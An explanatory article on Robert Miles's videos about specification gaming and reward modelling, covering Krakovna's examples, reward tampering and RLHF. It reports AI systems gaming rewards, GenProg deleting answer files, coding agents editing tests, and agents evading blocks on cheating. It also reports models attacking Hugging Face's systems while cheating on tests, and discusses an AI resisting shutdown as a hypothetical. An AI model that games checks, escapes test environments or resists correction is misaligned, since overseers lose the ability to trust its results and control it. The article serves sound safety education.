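# Robert Miles's videos on specification gaming and reward modelling

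## What are the two videos, and what problem do they address?

Robert Miles makes YouTube videos that explain AI safety research to the general public. AI safety is the study of how to build AI systems that reliably do what people want and don't cause serious harm. Two of his videos address the difficulty of writing down an objective that captures what people want. In "9 Examples of Specification Gaming", Miles presents real systems that met the objective their designers had written down but didn't do what the designers intended. In "Training AI Without Writing A Reward Function, with Reward Modelling", he explains how researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind got a system to learn its objective from human judgments instead of having someone write it down.

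### Miles and his approach

Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham and began making videos on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, before he started his own channel. By November 2023, his channel had 145,000 subscribers and its most popular video had about 600,000 views, according to the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show's *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)*. Miles has estimated that his Computerphile videos account for most of the time people have spent watching him.

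Miles explained why he works on YouTube in a 2021 interview with Spencer Greenberg, host of the Clearer Thinking podcast, titled *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)*. He said that people who learn an argument from a video or blog post often credit the book in conversation because it has more status, and admitted to doing this himself. If so, people overestimate how many learn ideas from books and underestimate how many learn them from videos, which leaves video neglected and open to explainers who can accept "a bit of a status hit". Miles also thinks that communicators simplify more than they need to. Greenberg was astonished that some of the technical videos had close to a million views. This suggests there is demand for them, though view counts don't measure how much viewers understood.

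Miles takes no income from YouTube. Supporters on the crowdfunding site Patreon and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid for the work. He was glad not to depend on advertising, because a channel that does has to chase as many viewers as possible, whether or not its explanations are good. He wants each video to be the best one on its subject, and sees no reason to make one if he would send a curious friend to somebody else's instead. As a result, he releases videos on a schedule he called sporadic, and he has abandoned a number of them halfway.

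### The two videos and who has used them

The reward modelling video seems to have come first, in December 2019. It covers a method that OpenAI and DeepMind presented in 2017, in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* and a parallel post by DeepMind (2017). A person compares examples of a system's behaviour, and the system infers the goal from these comparisons.

"9 Examples of Specification Gaming" was in circulation by 7 May 2020, when Bennett (2020), in *AI Gone wrong*, recommended it to a mailing list for system safety engineers as a funny video with a serious message. Ladkin (2020), in *AI Gone wrong*, seconded the recommendation about an hour later, writing that he doesn't normally have patience for "9+ minute videos" but that this one was "so on point". Just over two weeks earlier, DeepMind (2020) had published an article on specification gaming that mentioned a collection of around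 60 examples, which the researcher Victoria Krakovna maintains as a public list. Miles later said that he had picked nine he found particularly interesting, so they don't show how often specification gaming happens.

Those two emails are good evidence that working safety engineers found the video useful. Evidence from classrooms is mostly about Miles's other work. For example, *Week 3* of MIT's AI safety reading programme assigns his 2021 video on a different problem as core reading.

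His wider influence is easier to document, though only informally. For *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, which tried to compare the cost-effectiveness of YouTube channels about AI safety, Abramovitch (2025) asked about 50 people which creators they watched or liked best. All of them named Miles first, and three said that they work in AI safety because of his videos. Another video maker objected in the comments that Miles comes to mind first because he was there first. That may well be right, and we can't tell from a poll of one person's contacts, but being early doesn't explain why three people credit his videos for their choice of career.

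### Rewards and proxies

Both videos are about reinforcement learning, in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a physics simulator, and a reward function gives each action a numerical score. Training makes the agent more likely to take the kinds of action that led to high total scores.

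Write r₁ for the reward after the first action, r₂ for the reward after the second, and so on up to the last action, number T. Training pushes up the expected value of the sum

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

and the designer's wishes have no influence on the result except through those numbers. (Many algorithms also count later rewards for a little less, which changes the arithmetic and leaves the point alone.)

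In *Reward Hacking*, Hasegawa-Johnson tells students at the University of Illinois that the method's great attraction is that an agent can learn strategies its teachers didn't know. His example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In 2016 it played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that most observers took for a mistake. Analysis after the game suggested that the move had made a win by a very small margin much more likely. A narrow win is still a win in Go, so the move was strong. But the same kind of search will also find unforeseen ways to score well, and outside board games, scoring well is seldom the same as doing what the designers intended.

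They differ because designers usually can't measure what they want, so they measure a proxy, something that stands in for the goal but doesn't always match it. Exam results are a proxy for understanding, and a student can raise them by cramming without understanding the material any better. Miles gives another example in *Specification gaming* (2023), which he narrated for another YouTube channel, Rational Animations. He points out that paying a bot farm to watch the video would raise its view count without teaching anyone anything.

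DeepMind calls the resulting failure specification gaming, meaning that a system meets its objective exactly as written but doesn't produce the result its designers wanted. A student who copies a classmate's homework to get the marks is also gaming a specification.

### The boat race

The usual example is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game's score, which they used as the reward, counted the targets that a boat hit along the route. The score looks like a fair proxy for racing because a boat that races properly hits plenty of targets on its way.

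The agent found a harbour where the targets reappeared after each hit, and it circled there, hitting them repeatedly. According to the web explainer *Specification Gaming*, it scored roughly 20% higher than human players without finishing a single race. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the agent had learned to race better than people. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a briefing from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, uses the episode to explain the problem to policymakers.

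An example with invented numbers shows why circling can score more than finishing the course. Suppose an episode lasts at most 120 seconds. The course takes 90 seconds to complete and has 30 targets worth 10 points each. Crossing the finish line earns a 50-point bonus and ends the episode. The harbour has three more targets, also worth 10 points each. A boat can hit all three in a six-second circle, and they reappear in time for the next one. Getting in and out of the harbour takes no time.

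| What the boat does (invented numbers) | Total with a 50-point bonus | Total with a 200-point bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Races straight to the finish | 300 + 50 = 350 | 300 + 200 = 500 |
| Circles for all 120 seconds | 20 × 30 = 600 | 20 × 30 = 600 |
| Circles for 30 seconds, then races | 150 + 300 + 50 = 500 | 150 + 300 + 200 = 650 |

Circling earns 5 points a second and racing only about 3.3, so with the small bonus the boat does best by never finishing. The obvious fix, a bigger bonus, still doesn't make the boat race. As the last column shows, once the bonus passes 150 points, the best plan is to circle for as long as possible and cross the line at the last moment. A better fix is to stop the targets from reappearing, so that the harbour is worth 30 points only once, but the designer has to know about the harbour to think of that.

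A less capable agent might never have found the harbour. It would have gone around the course and collected its 350 points, and everyone would have been satisfied with the reward function. A flawed score can therefore look fine until a more capable agent exploits it, which is why *Specification Gaming* describes the problem as getting worse with capability.

The boat going round in circles hurts nobody, and its designers can switch it off and rewrite the score. Miles told Greenberg he doesn't think people can count on that remedy. A Go program deals only with the board, so it can't do anything about an engineer who reaches for the off switch. A system that acts in the wider world can take the off switch into account when it plans, and if it has a goal its makers don't share, it has a reason to get in their way. Greenberg compared this to sloppy steering, which matters little at five miles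 an hour but a great deal at 150. The boat supports Miles's premise that competent people can write a reasonable-looking score and get behaviour none of them wanted, but it isn't evidence for his further claim about resistance.

### Specification gaming or reward hacking?

Many authors would call the boat race reward hacking, but they disagree on how that term relates to specification gaming. BlueDot Impact's *Resources*, the notes for a course on AI safety, treats specification gaming as the broader term and reward hacking as the part of it that reinforcement learning agents do. Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced her list, also uses specification gaming broadly. It includes evolutionary algorithms, which breed many candidate solutions and keep those that score best on a "fitness function". These algorithms can exploit a badly written score as the boat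 did, even though they don't use reinforcement learning.

Others don't make the distinction. Hasegawa-Johnson gives "specification gaming" as another term for reward hacking. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, explains reward hacking with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food, water and daughter. Midas's genie isn't a reinforcement learning agent, so under BlueDot's usage the story would be an example of only the wider category.

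The boat race counts as both under all of these definitions, but the nested usage is still handier because it leaves a word for the cases without a reward. Two further distinctions are about more than labels. BlueDot separates the fault in the reward function, which it calls reward misspecification, from the behaviour that exploits the fault. The boat race's reward was misspecified from the day somebody adopted the score, but the hacking began only when an agent found the harbour. Krakovna limits her list to behaviour that is clearly a hack, which leaves out a boat that comes last because it steers badly.

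### How the videos fit together

Each repair to the boat's score required someone to notice the loophole first. "9 Examples of Specification Gaming" is about what happens when people write objectives by hand and miss the loopholes. The reward modelling video is about a way to avoid writing objectives by hand.

Reward modelling relies on the fact that people can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't define. CeSIA's *Learning from feedback*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, compares this to tasting a dish. You can tell that it is well cooked without knowing how to cook it, and a chef can learn from your verdict. In reward modelling, people judge what an agent does, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their verdicts, and the agent trains to maximise the prediction instead of a written score. A person who watched the boat loop around the harbour for ten seconds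 would mark it down, even if they hadn't anticipated that behaviour. The prediction is still a proxy for what that person wants, and its quality is limited by the quality of the verdicts used to train the reward model.

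## What do the examples of specification gaming show?

Miles chose his nine examples from a list that Victoria Krakovna published on 2 April 2018 with her post *Specification gaming examples in AI*. The list began with 30 entries, most of them found by other people. The writer Gwern Branwen and the researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan had each been collecting cases of AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended. Krakovna merged these collections into one spreadsheet and added a form for anyone to submit more.

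Many of the entries come from people who work with evolutionary algorithms. They had told each other such stories for years in talks and at conferences but had seldom written them down. Lehman, Clune and colleagues used the field's mailing lists to ask for stories, received more than 90 submissions and published 27 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

Krakovna's list grew to 50 entries through the form. At that point, she estimated that she had spent about ten hours on the list, and she was surprised by how many people used it. She thinks it caught on partly because it's fun to read about AI systems cheating. A later copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021, and 14 of them trace back to Lehman and colleagues.

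Five of the entries, which Miles may or may not have included, show how a sensible-looking measure can go wrong.

### Five cases

**Creatures that fall over.** In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures to move on land. Each creature was a set of connected blocks with a small neural network driving its joints, and both the body and the network could evolve. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movements. His fitness function was a creature's average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over instead of walking. Some added a somersault to get further.

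A simplified calculation shows why this scored well. When a thin tower of height H topples about its foot, its centre moves H/2 sideways. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of H/20 metres per second. A 20-metre tower therefore averages one metre per second without taking a step, and a tower twice as tall scores twice as much. Evolution can produce a taller body much more easily than it can coordinate several joints. Sims had to give each creature time to settle before he began to reward its movement.

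**Creatures that flip.** In 2008, Peter Krcah bred similar creatures to jump. The fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it occasionally produced a tall tower that stood still, because its centre of gravity was already high. Krcah then switched to measuring how far from the ground the block that started lowest got, which seemed to rule out towers.

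Scores rose nearly tenfold. When Krcah watched the creatures, they turned out to be long thin poles with a few large blocks on top. A creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot into the air. Krcah was measuring the foot block, so a longer pole scored higher, and the creature never had to jump.

**A repair program deleted the answers.** GenProg fixes bugs in other programs. Its user writes tests that a correct program would pass, and GenProg breeds variants of the faulty program, giving more offspring to those that pass more tests. In one experiment, which Westley Weimer described in 2013, the tests compared each variant's output with the correct output, stored in text files. A smaller difference meant a higher score.

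After several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still obviously broken. According to Lehman and colleagues, one variant had deleted the files with the correct output, and the test gave full marks when those files were missing, both to that variant and to all the others.

Researchers also used GenProg to repair a sorting program. It produced one that always returned an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only that nothing was out of order. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

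In 2017, Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. An agent rewarded only for a finished stack may never build one by chance, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a technique called reward shaping. One of these rewards depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, which is off the floor when the block sits on another block. The agent earned this reward by turning the red block over instead of stacking it.

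DeepMind's article *Specification Gaming* suggested that the agent earned more reward the higher it raised the block's face. A reader asked why the agent didn't then put the upside-down block on top of the blue one. Krakovna, who co-wrote the article, explained in the comments that the reward was a fixed amount for getting the face above 3 cm. Flipping the block earned the full amount, so doing anything harder would have earned nothing more. A better reward would also require the red block to be the right way up and lined up with the blue one, and it is easy to forget one of those conditions.

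Saunders and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play the Atari game Road Runner while studying how human intervention could make reinforcement learning safer. The agent was meant to play well, which includes staying alive and getting through the levels, but it killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2.

Agents in Atari games usually learn from the points they score, and points from an easy level count as much as points from a hard one. If an agent can lose a life and keep collecting points in level 1, it can score more by dying than by moving on to level 2, which it plays badly. This may be an exception to the idea that specification gaming gets worse as agents become more capable, because an agent that was good at level 2 would have less reason to avoid it.

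### Rewards for progress

Reward shaping also causes unintended behaviour in other entries. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent riding a simulated bicycle for getting closer to a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away. The agent rode in circles around the goal and collected the reward on every lap. The boat in CoastRunners had a similar incentive.

For loops like these there is a mathematical remedy, which Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that says how promising it is. For the bicycle, this could be the distance to the goal with a minus sign in front. Moving from situation s to situation s′ then earns

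Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

which is positive for progress and negative for going backwards. Over a whole journey from s₀ to sₙ, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). A lap that ends where it started earns nothing. (With discounting, the formula needs a small adjustment.) This keeps the extra rewards from changing which behaviour is best, but it can't help if the main reward is wrong. Sims had no shaping rewards to correct, because speed was his whole objective.

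### What went wrong in each case?

In four of the five cases, the designers chose the wrong measure. The simulators were working properly, because a real tower also moves sideways when it falls, and a real Lego block also has its bottom face on top when someone turns it over. In the fifth case, GenProg, similarity to the correct output was a reasonable measure of whether a program works, but the process that checked the similarity failed.

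Many other entries depend on faults in a simulator. When Sims tried to evolve swimming, his simulator calculated movement in small time steps, with errors that built up when something moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and got free energy from the errors, which pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. A few more entries show the range:

| What failed | What the designers wanted | What happened |
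|---|---|---|
| The measure | A robot vacuum cleaner that drives quickly without bumping into things | It drove backwards, because it had no bump sensors on its back |
| The measure | A simulated robot that makes pancakes | It threw the pancake as high as it could, to maximise the time before it hit the ground |
| The simulator | A program that brings a landing aircraft to a gentle stop | It applied forces so large that the simulator registered them as zero |
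| The simulator | Soft-bodied robots that move across a floor | They sank into the floor between time steps, and the simulator's correction pushed them along |
| The checking process | Neural networks that learn which foods are poisonous | They ignored the food, because safe and poisonous items always alternated |
| The checking process | A program that recognises what is in an image | It worked out the answer from where the image was stored on the hard drive |

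*Specification Gaming* argues that simulator faults are relevant outside simulators because the underlying problem is a false assumption, and designers make false assumptions about the real world too. For example, someone who builds a system to manage traffic might assume that the routing software has no security holes. A capable enough agent could find a hole and exploit it.

That example was hypothetical in 2020, but a real one occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) says the models were apparently trying to cheat on tests they had been given. The people running those tests had assumed that the models couldn't get out of the test environment, much as Sims had assumed that a creature couldn't get energy from nowhere.

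Some entries are hard to classify as failures. In one experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it couldn't open, expecting the arm to be able only to push a small box around. The algorithm found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper open, and the arm then picked the box up, achieving the aim of moving it to as many places as possible. DeepMind's researchers place such surprises on a spectrum from AlphaGo's famous move to the flipped Lego block, and they admit that they have no objective way to tell a clever solution from a cheat. The difference depends on what the designers wanted, which the score doesn't capture.

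### Reward gaming and reward tampering

Krakovna has used the list to separate two problems. Reward gaming happens when the designers choose the wrong reward function, as in the boat race. Reward tampering happens when they implement the reward function incorrectly, or when it is part of the environment and the agent can affect it. Her example of tampering is an agent that found a bug in the Atari game Qbert. The platforms started to blink, and the agent quickly collected close to a million points.

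The DeepMind article, which came later, uses "reward tampering" more narrowly, for an agent that changes the objective itself. An objective always exists somewhere physical, such as a computer file or a person's head. A traffic system that is supposed to satisfy its users would get a high score either by giving them good directions or by nudging them into wanting to go to places that are easier to reach. Under this definition, the Qbert agent exploited a bug but didn't tamper with its objective.

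One critic on the forum LessWrong asked why bugs or tampering would be a worry if a reward function perfectly captured what people meant. Krakovna replied in the discussion of *Specification Gaming* that people would still have to implement that function, using correct assumptions about the environment, and keep the agent from interfering with it. GenProg supports her answer. Its users had a good definition of success but still got broken programs, because they had stored the correct answers where the variants could delete them.

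When the list had 50 entries, Krakovna also wrote that there were no real examples of an agent gaining control of its reward, probably because agents at the time had too few actions available. GenProg looks like an early exception that fits her explanation. Deleting the answers isn't quite the same as rewriting the score, but it had the same effect. GenProg's variants were ordinary programs that could delete files, whereas most agents on the list could only move joints or press buttons in a game.

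AI systems that write code now have the same kind of access. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming problems in which an agent can easily cheat by editing the test files or by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

### Why not just close the loophole?

Krakovna found that when people hear about one example, they often respond that the designers can just close the loophole. She thinks this response is less convincing after 50 examples. Any one loophole can seem obvious in hindsight, but it's much less plausible that somebody should have predicted all 50.

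The 50 examples are good evidence that designers can't foresee every loophole, but weaker evidence that fixing loopholes one at a time doesn't work, because they come mostly from different tasks. If each task had only one loophole, designers could simply fix it. To find out whether that works, we need cases where people fixed a loophole and then tried the same task again.

Fixing the problem sometimes worked. Sims's creatures learned to move properly after he changed how he scored them, and Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg's users eventually got working repairs every time, by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. But Krcah's fix for the towers led to the poles, and two other attempts went worse.

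The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to respond to the test's unchanging inputs by not reproducing at all, and so survived. Ofria then made the inputs vary as they did in the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' reproduction, and they evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then reproduce faster outside it. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking reproduction rates along each family line and removing organisms that would have reproduced faster than their ancestors.

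In the other case, William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this, but the algorithm found an arrangement that broke a different physical law. At that point the physicists ended the collaboration.

Closing loopholes can work, but it may take several attempts, and each depends on somebody noticing that a high score is misleading. Krcah noticed by watching the creatures, because their scores alone looked like a breakthrough. All of these researchers could also fail harmlessly and run their experiments again.

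Today's AI agents make the strategy look less promising. Rogero describes how the team behind Qwen, a family of Chinese AI models, blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub that agents could use to cheat on a coding test. The agents tried to get around the block with other commands. A coding agent can look for a second loophole within a single attempt, while an evolutionary algorithm needs many generations to find one.

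### How often does it happen?

The list doesn't show how common specification gaming is, because it includes only the cases that went wrong, and nobody counted the total number of projects. Its 62 entries would be about 6% of 1,000 projects, but only about 0.06% of 100,000.

The entries aren't a random sample of failures either. Someone had to notice each one and think it was worth reporting. Lehman and colleagues then picked what they called a "greatest hits" collection from the submissions they received, and Krakovna and Miles were selective too. This selection makes the examples more striking than typical failures.

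But the list also leaves out many cases, because researchers who find a loophole usually fix it, rerun the experiment and publish only the final result. Lehman and colleagues believe that evolutionary algorithms probably surprise people most often when researchers select for something other than what they intended. This is the informed judgment of people who run these experiments, not a measurement.

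The list does prove that specification gaming is real and that it isn't limited to one method. Its entries go back to the early 1980s, when a program called Eurisko won a war game two years in a row by exploiting the rules, for example by spending its budget on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. In 2018, 24 years after Sims's creatures fell over, David Ha let a reinforcement learning agent redesign its own body, and it grew extremely long legs and reached its goal by falling forward. Sims and Ha used different algorithms and got nearly the same trick, which supports DeepMind's view that the fault lies in how people specify the task and not in the learning algorithm.

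Measuring how often specification gaming happens requires giving systems a fixed set of tasks and counting how many times they cheat, which researchers now do. The evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a test called MirrorCode. Results are very different for other combinations of models and tasks.

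Unlike a list of anecdotes, such tests can also check DeepMind's prediction that the problem will get harder as AI systems become more capable. The results so far are mixed. Rogero cites a study by the software company Cursor in which more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models, and another study, SpecBench, in which more capable models cheated less.

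## How can an AI system be trained without a written reward function?

In all of those examples, somebody wrote the objective as a rule before training began. The method Miles explains in the reward modelling video replaces the written rule with a prediction of what a person would prefer. In its best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips.

### Recognising a backflip

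Anyone watching Hopper can tell whether it has done a backflip. It's much harder to define a backflip in a formula, which can only use what the simulator measures, such as heights, angles and speeds. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing one for comparison. It multiplied the robot's backward roll by a factor that grew with its height and two other measurements, each with a hand-chosen weight. The robot learned to flip, but the researchers found the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip it learned from human judgments.

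People can teach an AI system some tasks by demonstrating them. But Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this is difficult with robots that have many joints and aren't shaped like people. A person could also watch the agent and reward it by hand, but agents can need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying someone to watch all of it would cost too much. The researchers instead collected a small number of human judgments and trained a reward model to predict the rest.

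Researchers asked people to compare two pieces of behaviour instead of scoring one, because people's comparisons were more consistent than their scores. It's hard to say whether a clumsy half-flip deserves a 3 or a 4, but easy to say that it's better than falling over.

### How the training works

The agent starts by acting at random. Training then has four parts:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and the software records what it does.
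2. The software shows a person two clips of this behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better one, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model changes to fit the choices that the person has made so far. The software ignores the "can't tell" answers.
4. The agent trains to collect as much predicted reward as it can, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

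All of this happens at the same time, so the agent keeps practising while the person is still deciding. The person has to keep comparing new clips because the agent's behaviour changes. Hopper's early clips mostly show a robot flailing, and a reward model fitted only to those would have little basis for scoring a nearly complete flip. New clips also let the person mark down bad habits as they appear.

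The software is designed to avoid asking the person about clips that would do little to improve the reward model. It trains an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averages their predictions to get the reward. It then draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and shows the person those on which the three models' predictions differ most. If all three already predict that the person will choose the left-hand clip, the answer probably won't change the models much. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

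### Turning choices into rewards

The reward model produces a number for each moment of a clip. Call the sum of these numbers R1 for clip 1 and R2 for clip 2. The model's predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

where exp(R) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power R. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper from 1952. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

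If R1 = 2 and R2 = 1, then exp(R1) is about 7.39 and exp(R2) is about 2.72, so the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the gap between the totals matters.

The software then measures how far the prediction was from the person's answer, using the cross-entropy loss. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. For a tie, it is the average of the losses for the two choices.

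| The person's answer | Loss | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 is better | −ln(0.73) = 0.31 | Raises R1 and lowers R2 a little |
| It's a tie | 0.81 | Moves R1 and R2 closer together |
| Clip 2 is better | −ln(0.27) = 1.31 | Lowers R1 and raises R2 a lot |

Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. With this formula, the size of the push on each total is the difference between the predicted probability and the answer, which is 1 if the person picks clip 1 and 0 if they pick clip 2, so unexpected answers change the model most. Here the model predicted 0.73, so the push is 0.27 if the person picks clip 1 and 0.73, nearly three times as strong, if they pick clip 2.

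The same network scores every clip. Adjusting its score for one clip also changes the rewards for similar moments in clips that nobody has seen, so a few hundred choices can guide many hours of practice.

People also press the wrong key sometimes. If R1 were 10 points higher than R2, the formula would give clip 2 a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of being chosen, and a single mistaken choice of clip 2 would produce a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues reduced the effect of such mistakes by assuming that the person answers at random 10% of the time. Neither clip's probability can then fall below 5%, which limits the loss to about 3.

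### What the agents learned

Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons between pairs of clips, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI describes this as 900 bits of feedback because each choice carries about one bit of information. The agent practiced for about 70 simulated hours. Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, so the person saw roughly 45 minutes of footage, about 1% of the agent's practice time.

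The researchers taught two other new behaviours in the same way. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, where players normally try to overtake, an agent learned from 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars for much of the game, though changes in the background confused it.

These behaviours had no score, so researchers could judge the results only by looking at them. To measure how well the method worked, Christiano and colleagues also tried it on tasks that already had a reward function, and hid the reward from the agent. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score on the screen. Contractors did most of the comparisons, taking three to five seconds for each one and 30 minutes to five hours for each task.

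On eight simulated-robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that used the real reward. The researchers also replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with more real reward. With 1,400 of the program's answers, agents did slightly better than those trained on the real reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model assigns reward to behaviour that usually comes before success, which works like reward shaping.

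Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. When the program supplied the answers, agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider but never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. Human answers usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. In Enduro, however, training on human feedback worked better than training the same algorithm on the game's own score. An untrained driver rarely overtakes anyone by chance, so it seldom earns points to learn from, but the contractors tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards overtaking.

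The agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to follow. Leike, Martic and Legg wrote in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that the method "failed to work at all" on Qbert and Breakout. That overstates the failure on Breakout if it includes the tests that used a program's answers instead of human feedback, in which agents reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough comparisons.

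The human results are less certain than the program's because they each come from a single training run. The researchers themselves also gave the feedback for the three new behaviours, so the backflip isn't evidence that someone unfamiliar with the project could have taught it.

The contractors had written instructions. For Hopper's ordinary task, moving forward, they were to judge by movement to the right first and use height as a tiebreaker. Someone had still written down an objective, but in English for a person to read. This is easier than writing a formula, because a person can apply an instruction sensibly to behaviour its author never imagined. The backflip is a better example of teaching something that is hard to define.

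Christiano and colleagues estimated that paying people the US minimum wage to make 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing needed to train an Atari agent.

### Separating the goal from the behaviour

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned the method into a broader plan for getting AI systems to do what their users intend. In this plan, the reward model learns what to achieve and the agent learns how to achieve it.

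This separation makes failures easier to diagnose. If Hopper keeps falling over, researchers can check whether the reward model gives falls a high score or whether the agent hasn't found the behaviour that scores best. They can also use a more capable agent without changing the rest of the method. Because the person only has to judge the results, the agent could become better at the task than the person is.

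The plan depends on the assumptions that a reward model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues support the second assumption with an example from computer science. Finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start can take an enormous amount of computation, but checking a proposed route is quick.

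That is good evidence for tasks with a clear test of success, but weaker evidence that people can judge something like business advice. Leike and colleagues also acknowledge that when the answer to a question is just "yes" or "no", checking it can be as hard as working it out. They propose asking for an explanation too, since explanations are usually easier to judge than to produce. This only works if people can tell a sound explanation from a merely convincing one.

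They also left open whose preferences a system should follow when people disagree. The plan covers one agent and one user, and they didn't promise it would succeed.

### Getting help with the judging

Some results are too long or too technical for a person to judge alone. For example, someone training an agent to write fantasy novels would have to read two whole books to make a single comparison.

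Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which the person first trains assistants for simpler tasks. For the novel, the assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. A person can judge a plot summary far more easily than write a novel, so they can train these assistants with ordinary reward modelling. The person then uses the assistants' reports to compare novels, and those comparisons train the novel-writing agent.

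The person trains agent A₁ without help, uses A₁ to help judge A₂, then uses A₂ to help judge A₃, and continues for as many steps as necessary. For example, to judge an agent that runs experiments and writes research papers, the person could use an assistant that checks whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper reports them accurately. With each step, the person does a smaller share of the judging and has to trust the assistants more.

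This works only if the assistants cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the plot makes sense, the agent isn't rewarded for writing one that does. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose how to divide up the judging and another look for anything missing.

Mistakes could also build up from one step to the next. If each step has a 5% chance of introducing a serious error that nobody catches later, the chance of completing ten steps without one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Leike and colleagues hoped that using several assistants, and training some to look for mistakes, would make the process correct itself. They called this an important open question, and their paper proposes the approach without testing it.

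### From backflips to language models

In 2019, the year Miles released the video, researchers began applying reward modelling to language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, where it became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (print edition July 2026) traces the method through a 2020 project on summarising text to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2022 to follow instructions. ChatGPT then made the technique famous.

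The language model takes the place of the agent, and its answers take the place of the clips. The basic recipe has three stages:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of questions and good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of just continuing the text.
2. People compare different answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to predict their choices.
3. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

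The formula is the same as Hopper's, but R1 and R2 are now the scores of two answers. Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling* that developers usually build the reward model from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs a single number. For InstructGPT, people ranked between four and nine answers to each question. Ranking four answers gives six pairs to learn from, and nine gives 36.

Hopper began with random movements, while a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text before RLHF begins. Lambert illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. A model with only this initial training named George W. Bush but then rambled about the governor of Florida and an unrelated law. A model with further training, including RLHF, gave Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped. Both models had the relevant knowledge, and the further training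 mainly changed how the model used it.

### Reward models in 2026

RLHF is now one of several methods developers use after a language model's initial training. Lambert credits it mainly with improving style and other qualities that are hard to measure, such as how warmly a chatbot responds to someone panicking about a presentation. Direct preference optimisation, published in 2023, can learn from the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

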